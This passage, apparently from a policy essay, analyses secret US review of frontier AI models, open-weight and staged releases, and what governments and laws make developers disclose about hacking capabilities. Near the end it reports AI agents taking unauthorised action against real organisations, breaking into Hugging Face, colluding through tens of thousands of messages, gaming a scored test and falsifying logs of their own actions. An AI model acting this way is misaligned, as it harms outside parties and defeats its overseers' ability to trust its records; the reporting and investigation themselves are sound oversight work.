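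This is close to the selective sharing that Swire recommended, and secrecy about unrepaired flaws is easy to justify. Secrecy about the terms on which companies join is harder to justify, because the terms would be of little use to a hacker and a small utility would want to read them before deciding whether to join. Ropes & Gray advised its clients to check whether someone suing them could later obtain their reports by subpoena, and whether existing legal protections would cover everything they shared.

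The Treasury had to consult the NSA in setting up the clearinghouse, but section 2(d) has no rule for cases where the NSA would rather exploit a flaw than have it repaired.

### What is known about the framework

Almost everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended a briefing or heard about one. Their accounts mostly agree, but several may come from the same few people.

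Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. But on the morning of 4 August, Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. Perhaps the three had seen the draft but not the finished version.

Later that day the office briefed companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Axios reported a month later that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies were essentially relying on memory for what the framework asked of them.

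The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That definition is so loose that a source paraphrased it to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The order instead covers models that pass the NSA's threshold, so an open-weight model that passed would count under the order but not under the framework. The two definitions could be compatible if the framework describes which models companies should submit and the NSA then tests them, but outsiders can't confirm that without the framework's text.

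Sources also told Axios that officials from several agencies would take part in the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and detailed logs would record who used it. Employees would have limited access, but Axios did not say whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts how companies use their unreleased models internally. That would be an important safety measure, since one of the models behind July's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face was unreleased. If it means government employees, the rule is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

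Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers could then test roughly what users would get, including the safeguards. But by that stage, a developer with a launch date and waiting customers will be less willing to make large changes, and its staff may already have been using the model for months.

The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release, according to Axios' sources. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer presumably matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

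The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open-weight models once their developers have released them, which leaves open what might happen before release. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the briefing that they might include open models later. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer pointed out that a scheme based on cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is surely right, but that doesn't explain why American open models should also be exempt.

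### Whether the review is voluntary

The best test so far is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June, although it came before officials had finished the framework. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

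The next day Altman told staff in a memo quoted by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not name them. The public got the model on 9 July.

OpenAI's tests had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the company's "critical" level for cyber capability. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. Axios' source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. So in June the government seems to have judged the model by whether it resembled Mythos, a competitor's product, and OpenAI could do little to show that it didn't.

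Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had a real choice. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a request and says the company agreed because this was the strongest path to wider release within weeks. OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the shutdown of Anthropic's models. Altman later called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release the model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

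That last statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. Both could be true if officials approved individual customers during the preview but never formally decided on the general release. Even so, officials would have exercised considerable control over access while the government disclaimed preclearance. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, and Altman introduced the limited launch on social media with the words "Bad news".

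Critics on both left and right concluded that the government was effectively licensing models. The Center for American Progress called the scheme voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, used similar language and presented the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as confirming a prediction its author had made when Trump signed the order. Just Security noted that a mandatory scheme would need a statute, and expected courts to block one that lacked plausible legal backing. But a court can act only if someone sues, and a company that agrees to a request has nothing to sue over, so the scheme's informality shields it from judicial review.

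Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The closest evidence is from two weeks earlier, when Anthropic declined a request to withdraw Fable and received an export order the same day. OpenAI's executives probably took that into account, though other factors may also have influenced them.

The order is therefore legally voluntary, but "voluntary" poorly describes the position of a company whose model worries officials. The word may fit other companies. Forlini reports that Google also gave the government a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it in July, and mentions no pressure or dispute. Firms with weaker models may never hear from the government.

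The arrangement gives companies less protection than a licensing law, which would normally set criteria and a deadline and provide some way to appeal. Five Democratic senators asked for much the same in a letter of 3 August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how an affected company could present technical evidence and seek reconsideration, and what legal authority officials relied on when they informally asked a developer to change a model while raising the prospect of export controls.

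### Reports that the government has rejected models

On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

If confirmed, this would be the most important fact about the scheme, but the evidence is thin. VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, drew on a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco but cited no source for the claim, not even an unnamed official. He did not identify the models or their developers. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, or that they asked for more safeguards and the company postponed its launch. "Several" might mostly refer to the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6, which were already publicly known, though his remark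 about hidden scrutiny suggests that he had other cases in mind.

If there were other cases, the government is rejecting models, which section 3 does not provide for. The section allows it to designate a model, examine it and help choose its first users. The White House's statement on the day of signing that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" could still be true, because of the word "all". In Pozen's terms, though, the rejections would be a deeper secret than the framework, because people know the framework exists and can ask for it.

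VandeHei called the NSA's role "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right, since an agency that found a model capable of breaking into power stations should want to delay its release. But the NSA could publish how many models it examined, delayed and rejected each year without helping attackers, and voters could then see whether the review was a testing programme or a licensing system.

### The case for withholding the framework

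*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The Daily Signal mentions two defences: national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. A fuller case for secrecy has to be made on the government's behalf, and part of it is strong.

Developers might tune their models to avoid review. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 20 tasks, and a model that solves at least 12 is covered. A developer whose model solves 13 could train it to fail two, and the model would escape designation while remaining almost as dangerous. To do this, the developer would need to know the tasks and preferably the pass mark, which is a good reason to keep both secret, especially from developers.

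The argument doesn't apply to the framework. The companies best able to game a review have already attended the briefing, so withholding the text from newspapers and universities doesn't stop them. A definition as loose as "state-of-the-art" also leaves little to game. And the review is described as voluntary, so a developer could avoid it by declining. Evasion is a concern only if declining would hurt the developer, or if companies would value an official finding that their model wasn't covered.

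Publication might also show foreign governments what American officials fear. If 15 of the 20 tasks involved industrial control systems, a foreign intelligence service could infer that the NSA was worried about power stations and factories, and perhaps less worried about something else. This is another strong argument for keeping the tasks secret. It would justify removing a passage from the framework if that passage listed particular threats, but the reported reference to "national security risks" reveals no more than the order does.

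Companies' data also need protection, because an unreleased model is extremely valuable and no developer would hand one over without assurances. But the framework sets out how officials should handle models that companies submit later, so it need not contain anyone's weights or test results. Officials should withhold descriptions of the building, network or security software that protects the models, because those details could help a thief. Telling the public that the government keeps access logs is harmless and might deter theft.

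The document keeps changing, but agencies often publish drafts, and frequent changes make publication more useful because companies need to know which version applies to them. Secrecy during the negotiations is easier to defend, because officials and companies could try out ideas without committing themselves. That would justify withholding the drafts and the companies' edits, but not the resulting text.

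| Part of the scheme | Tuning by developers | Revealing officials' fears | Protecting company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and pass mark | Strong reason | Strong reason | Little bearing |
| Definition of a covered model | Weak, if as vague as reported | Weak, unless it lists threats | No bearing |
| How to submit a model, and who reviews it | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
| Storage and security measures | No bearing | Little bearing | Strong for technical details |
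| Criteria for choosing partners | Little bearing | Weak | No bearing |

Only the top row describes the classified benchmarking. The other four cover matters that the framework reportedly includes or that the order suggests it should. The only strong reason for secrecy among those four supports removing some details. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, reached much the same view without seeing the text. He told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

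### The case for publishing it

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter. Other signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more. These groups would probably disagree about what the framework should contain, so their joint request to make it public is more persuasive.

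The signatories argued that the public cannot hold the government accountable for a process it cannot see, and that Congress needs the framework's text because it is writing its own rules for frontier models. The argument about Congress is especially strong, because lawmakers could easily duplicate or contradict the framework without knowing it, and their staff should not have to piece together its contents from Axios's reporting.

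The letter is less careful about what the framework does. Its signatories wrote that the framework contains the power to deny or restrict public access to models, although Trump's order gave officials no such power. They may have been describing practice rather than law. They also asked for the framework's "standards" without saying whether these included the NSA's threshold. The five senators had been clearer, asking for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

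People in the industry told Semafor that smaller companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for review because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to be "government-approved". The security review might then give larger rivals a commercial advantage.

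This complaint is easy to overstate. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, and a start-up that avoids a month's delay benefits. The complaint is strongest for a company approaching the frontier, which must decide how much to spend on security and when to promise customers a launch without knowing whether the government will review its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, know roughly what the rules are and helped edit them.

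The White House has said little in reply beyond its August remark that unclassified documents need not be broadcast to everyone. Asked in September about the missing incident process, an official told Axios that the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the ...". Semafor reported that officials at the August briefing also promised a public event to promote the framework. By mid-October, when Conner wrote, they still had not published its text, and Protect Democracy was suing to obtain it.

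## Open-weight and staged release

The unpublished review framework leaves out open-weight models, although the US government had already publicly discussed their dangers for months in 2024. A federal telecommunications agency invited public comment on whether to restrict such models, and published its reasons for advising against it. Companies have decided for themselves how widely to release models that worry them, and some have shown outsiders much more evidence than others.

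### From internal use to open weights

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with selected partners, offer access over the internet, or let anyone download the weights. A few developers who release weights also publish the training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released this way. Most well-known open models don't qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

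Wider release generally lets outsiders check more and leaves a government less to take back:

| Release | What outsiders can check | What a government can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | What the company chooses to tell them | The whole model, if officials know it exists |
| Selected partners | What the partners are free to repeat | Any partner's access |
| Access over the internet | The model's answers, with its safeguards on | Everyone's access, within hours |
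| Downloadable weights | Its abilities without safeguards, and its inner workings | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Weights, data and code | Also how the developer made it | Nothing that people have already copied |

The June order against Anthropic illustrates the third row. Less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, nobody outside the company could use Fable. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have done almost nothing to stop people from using the model.

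### The 2024 inquiry

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with downloadable weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, in February 2024 and allowed 30 days for replies. The NTIA asked how many people must be able to get a model's weights for them to count as "widely available", and how long open models usually take to match closed ones. It also asked how the risks and benefits of open and closed models compare, which safeguards could work after release, and how a government could plan for a technology that keeps changing.

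NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Its report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in July and relied on a test of marginal risk. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for an open model than for a comparable closed one, greater than the risk from older technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models that people can already download. For example, an open model's ability to write fraudulent emails fails the first condition if a closed chatbot writes them just as readily. Its ability to provide a recipe for poison fails the second if anyone can find the recipe with a search engine.

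NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, helped people make biological or chemical weapons more than the internet did. It judged the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. The evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now and monitor them. It said officials should collect evidence, measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and keep enough expertise to act if the danger grew.

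This security policy was made in public, and it is hard to find anything in it that would have helped an attacker. The commenters argued about kinds of risk and published studies, and generally agreed that marginal risk was the right thing to measure. An opponent of the advice could see which condition it depended on and try to show that a newer model met it.

NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when nobody could recall the copies. The third condition also allows risk to build up across releases. If each new open model scores five points higher than the last on a test of hacking, no single release adds much risk beyond what people can already download, but ten releases raise the score by 50 points. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another, but under that condition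 officials have little reason to object to any particular release.

### What has changed since 2024

Trump revoked the Biden order behind NTIA's inquiry in January 2025, days after the Diffusion Rule had exempted open weights from its controls. According to Mozilla, which supports open models, policymakers in Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Government policy is therefore roughly what it was after the inquiry, but the models are far more capable than those NTIA studied.

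Open models trail closed ones by a few months, though estimates differ. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the gap. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can train for questions they have seen.

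Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with that of closed models from six or seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, is a much harder case for NTIA's advice than anything available in 2024. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with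 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. These results are evidence that GLM-5.3 poses a greater risk than comparable closed models, which was NTIA's first condition. Anthropic sells a closed competitor and had a commercial reason to publish such a finding, but CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Nathan Lambert replied that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. It does so only a little, because a month is a short time and someone running a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so investigators would often not know which model an attacker had used.

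### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A company that is unsure about a model's risks can release it in stages, widening access as it learns more. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Its evidence was benchmark scores and sample texts, including a news story about unicorns that spoke English. The samples showed that GPT-2 wrote well for its time but not that anyone would misuse it, and many researchers suspected a publicity stunt.

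OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Before the full release, it gave several universities early access. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy of it for anyone to download. When OpenAI published the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

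OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model did little harm and produced some useful research. Because OpenAI eventually published the model, anyone could later judge whether the company's fears had been reasonable. They now look exaggerated for GPT-2, although people use its successors to write a great deal of spam.

Anthropic had much better evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It described several flaws that the model had found in real software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Most of the flaws the model found had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could not describe them. For some of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document describing the flaw, which does not reveal the document's contents. Once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can check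 that it matches the hash, which proves that Anthropic did not write it later. Until then, readers cannot learn how serious the flaw is.

AISI also tested the model that spring and counted its jump in long hacking tasks among the largest it had seen. Outsiders who distrusted Anthropic could therefore consult an independent result, which nobody could do for GPT-2 in February 2019. Most outsiders still could not use the model, and Anthropic did not plan to publish its weights.

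Anthropic chose the recipients through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and gave access to some 40 other organisations without listing them all. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The total comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can check individual flaws as suppliers announce fixes.

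A company is in some ways a poor judge of who should get such a model. It knows its customers, but intelligence agencies know far more about who is trying to steal or misuse the technology. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that classification keeps this information from being shared, and describes the June shutdown as a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up rules as they went. The government might choose better, but Lutnick kept his list of Mythos partners secret in June, whereas Anthropic had at least named some of its recipients.

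Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, which lasted about four months, until GLM-5.3 appeared in August. Everyone benefits when a partner repairs a widely used browser, but that repair doesn't fix a hospital's own booking software. If the hospital wasn't a partner, it may have first gained access to a model with such security skills and few safeguards at the same time as criminals did.

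### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to make its model worse at hacking before letting anyone download it. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%.

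The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new training would have added about 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them, or about a sixth. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. By NTIA's third condition, even the uncut version would have added only about five points to what people could already download, and the released version added nothing. Anyone applying that condition strictly would have considered the cuts unnecessary. Moonshot's caution was still worthwhile, because the world is somewhat safer if every developer makes such cuts than if each cites the others' models as a reason not to.

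Removing knowledge from a model is in principle harder to undo than training it to refuse requests, because less of the knowledge remains for a user to recover. But a user with suitable data can train some of that knowledge back in, and NTIA noted in 2024 that researchers knew little about how well such methods work.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing an unflattering comparison, which Maier (2026) calls "a frank account" in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. He also points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were available. Researchers can now test the released model, but not the uncut version that scored 90.5%, because Moonshot did not release it. Without the training data, they also cannot see what Moonshot removed.

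AISI published its own results on 8 December, about five weeks after the weights became available, and found that Kimi performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. These are too few attempts for the difference to be meaningful. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model solved the hardest network. A successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need to jailbreak it.

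So the model Moonshot had deliberately weakened was about as good at these attacks as one that Commerce had put under export controls six months earlier.

### Independent scrutiny against recall

Open weights allowed AISI to test Moonshot's model without the company's permission, and Moonshot could not switch off the model halfway through or set conditions on what the institute published. A university could repeat the work. Researchers can also remove an open model's safeguards to find out what it is capable of, or study its inner workings, which a closed model's customers cannot do. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from holding too much power.

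Scrutiny mostly comes after release, which is a problem when a model's weights are open. If AISI had found that Kimi could break into any hospital's computer systems, it could have warned the hospitals, but neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. With a closed model, the developer might be able to add a filter within days.

The largest models are less difficult to recall than smaller ones because fewer people can run them on their own machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even if each took only half a byte, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of a home computer. Most people who want to run it will rent machines from a cloud company, and a government can order that company to stop hosting it. NTIA made a similar point about legal takedowns. But a foreign intelligence service or a successful criminal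 gang can buy its own machines.

The case for open weights is strong when a model has modest abilities, because outsiders can learn a lot from studying it and little about it is likely to need recalling. The case weakens as the worst thing a tester might discover becomes more serious. A developer can get some of the benefits of outside scrutiny, and keep the option of withholding the weights, by first letting independent testers examine them privately and report freely on what they find. This delays publication by some weeks and gives outsiders less than full openness would, but the testers would report while the developer could still decide not to publish.

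### Reviewing closed models alone

Reviewing only closed models is defensible. They reach new abilities first, so officials who test them learn what open models will probably be able to do some months later. Moonshot and Zhipu were never likely to give the NSA an unreleased model, but the US government can test their models once the weights are public. CAISI openly tested GLM-5.3 in September, despite the reported instruction to pause its public reports. In July, it had also worked with AISI to publish NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which NIST cautioned was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

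The exclusion makes less sense for American open models. If officials miss a problem in a closed model, they can ask for it to be withdrawn, but they can act on an open model only before its release. Review before release therefore matters more for open models. The exclusion does little harm while American open models trail by as much as Ergo does, but it would also apply if a company published the weights of its best model, which is when review would matter most.

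The rapid progress of open models also limits the value of keeping findings about closed models secret. Suppose the NSA had found in June that Mythos 5 could take over a small company network, and classified the result. By November anyone with enough computing power could have found the same ability in Kimi, and AISI reported it publicly in December. The NSA's test tasks may need protection for longer, but a finding about what a model can do seems to lose most of its sensitivity within about half a year. Defenders need a warning before then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has publicly given them a general one, saying that the abilities of today's best closed models are likely to reach open-weight models in 2027.

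## What the public is told about dangerous capabilities

Warnings like that one are based on tests of particular models. Most people learn of these tests from a number in a news story, after a developer, an evaluator and sometimes a government have decided what to leave out of the published results.

### From the laboratory to the news

The developer usually tests a new model first and summarises the results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. It may judge the model against thresholds it wrote itself. Under one of OpenAI's two criteria, a model reaches the "critical" cyber level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Outsiders can read that definition and dispute whether a model meets it, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified threshold.

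Private evaluators and government institutes then test some models again. They generally need the developer's agreement to see an unreleased model, and they accept confidentiality terms in return. Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 frontier systems within about two years.

Evaluators have good reason to leave the steps of a working attack out of published reports, along with any test tasks they plan to reuse. Developers also ask for cuts to protect commercial secrets. These cuts are harder for readers to judge, because readers can't tell whether a missing detail would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company.

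### The British report on Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the simulated company network that AISI reported on in December, took five months to design, build and secure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, and AISI published its results two weeks later. Customers could use the model before they could read AISI's results, although OpenAI's card had already rated the model critical.

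AISI disclosed a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the technical report. The models started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline was the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50.

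The institute also published facts that make its result less impressive. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no security staff were watching the network. A misconfigured router let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network. Next time, the institute will test models starting outside the network separately from models starting with a foothold.

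AISI gave less detail about the attacks themselves. By Zorz's account of the report, the models formed hypotheses, built or repaired tools, and drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. This description shows that the models did more than run known programs, but it is far too general for anyone to repeat an attack from it. AISI could describe the router mistake precisely, because the mistake existed only in its simulation.

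Other information is missing because AISI has not collected it, not because AISI withheld it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it has not yet run other companies' models on the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test those models.

AISI does not publish everything. In July, when it estimated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, it compared the gap with findings from "internal evaluations" it had run in 2025. But it has been open about its own failures. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, and found that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published this a week later, and that openness makes its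 reports on other organisations' models easier to believe.

### What CAISI publishes

The American centre, CAISI, used to publish similar work. In late 2024, its predecessor and AISI released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates.

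The evidence that the government halted public AI capability reports in June 2026 is weaker than the frequent repetition of the claim suggests. It comes from unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed what looks like the same story on 10 June, so it is not independent confirmation. Senator Budd's letter also relied on press reports. The instruction is often attributed to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, but nobody seems to have published an order or confirmed it under their own name. Otto (2026), in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*, reported in November that Cairncross was leaving the post, which will make it harder for Congress to get an answer from him.

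There is better evidence that CAISI began telling the public less. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and added that Congress had begun asking why. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The two former officials in the story described CAISI's new informal reporting to the White House, so their accounts don't confirm who ordered a halt to publication. The centre also lost two directors. One was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

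"Stopped" is too strong, because CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July and openly tested GLM-5.3 in September. If there was an instruction, it either had exceptions or did not last. The pattern is still awkward for the administration, because CAISI has recently told the public about the abilities of Chinese models, while Americans have had to learn about the abilities of OpenAI's models from the British government. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and report on it without permission, whereas it tests American models under agreements that protect companies' secrets. That could be an innocent explanation for the difference, although AISI also tests by agreement and still published its findings.

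### What the law makes companies disclose

Legislators can require companies to publish information that a government institute does not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then rewrote it to resemble California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

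| Rule | What the public gets | What the company may remove | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments when a model is released | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
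| EU code | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The full framework and a detailed report on each model |

SB 53 handles redaction sensibly. A company that redacts information must describe what kind it was and why it was removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is close to Gutmann and Thompson's condition that officials be open about the fact that they are withholding details. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a published summary has some legal weight even if nobody outside the company can check it.

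The law does not require a company to publish its test tasks, the number of attempts or the individual results. "We tested the model for cyberattack risk and found it acceptable" might be a poor summary, but it would be difficult to prove unlawful. Companies must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and does not name the companies.

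The EU wrote its code publicly. Independent experts led the drafting, more than 1,000 participants took part, and three drafts appeared before the final version in July 2025. But the model report, the most important document for judging a particular model, goes to the European Commission's AI Office. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and what it did in each relevant evaluation, which would let an official see whether a test was far too easy. The public gets a high-level summary, and a company need not publish even that for a model that is about as safe as an existing one.

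It is mostly reasonable to debate the rules openly and keep reports about the models confidential. This arrangement relies on the AI Office having enough experts to read the reports, and voters can't see whether it does. Some American lawmakers want to go further than disclosure. Senators Cantwell and Rounds have urged the Trump administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

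### METR's investigation at OpenAI

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that an internal research prototype, never intended for release, was mainly responsible. SB 53's public summaries accompany a release, so they would not have covered that prototype. The quarterly summaries of internal risks would have covered it, but those go to the state.

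The public nevertheless learned a lot, because OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

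OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions that METR could investigate. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation, and its planned repairs. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on the premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report.

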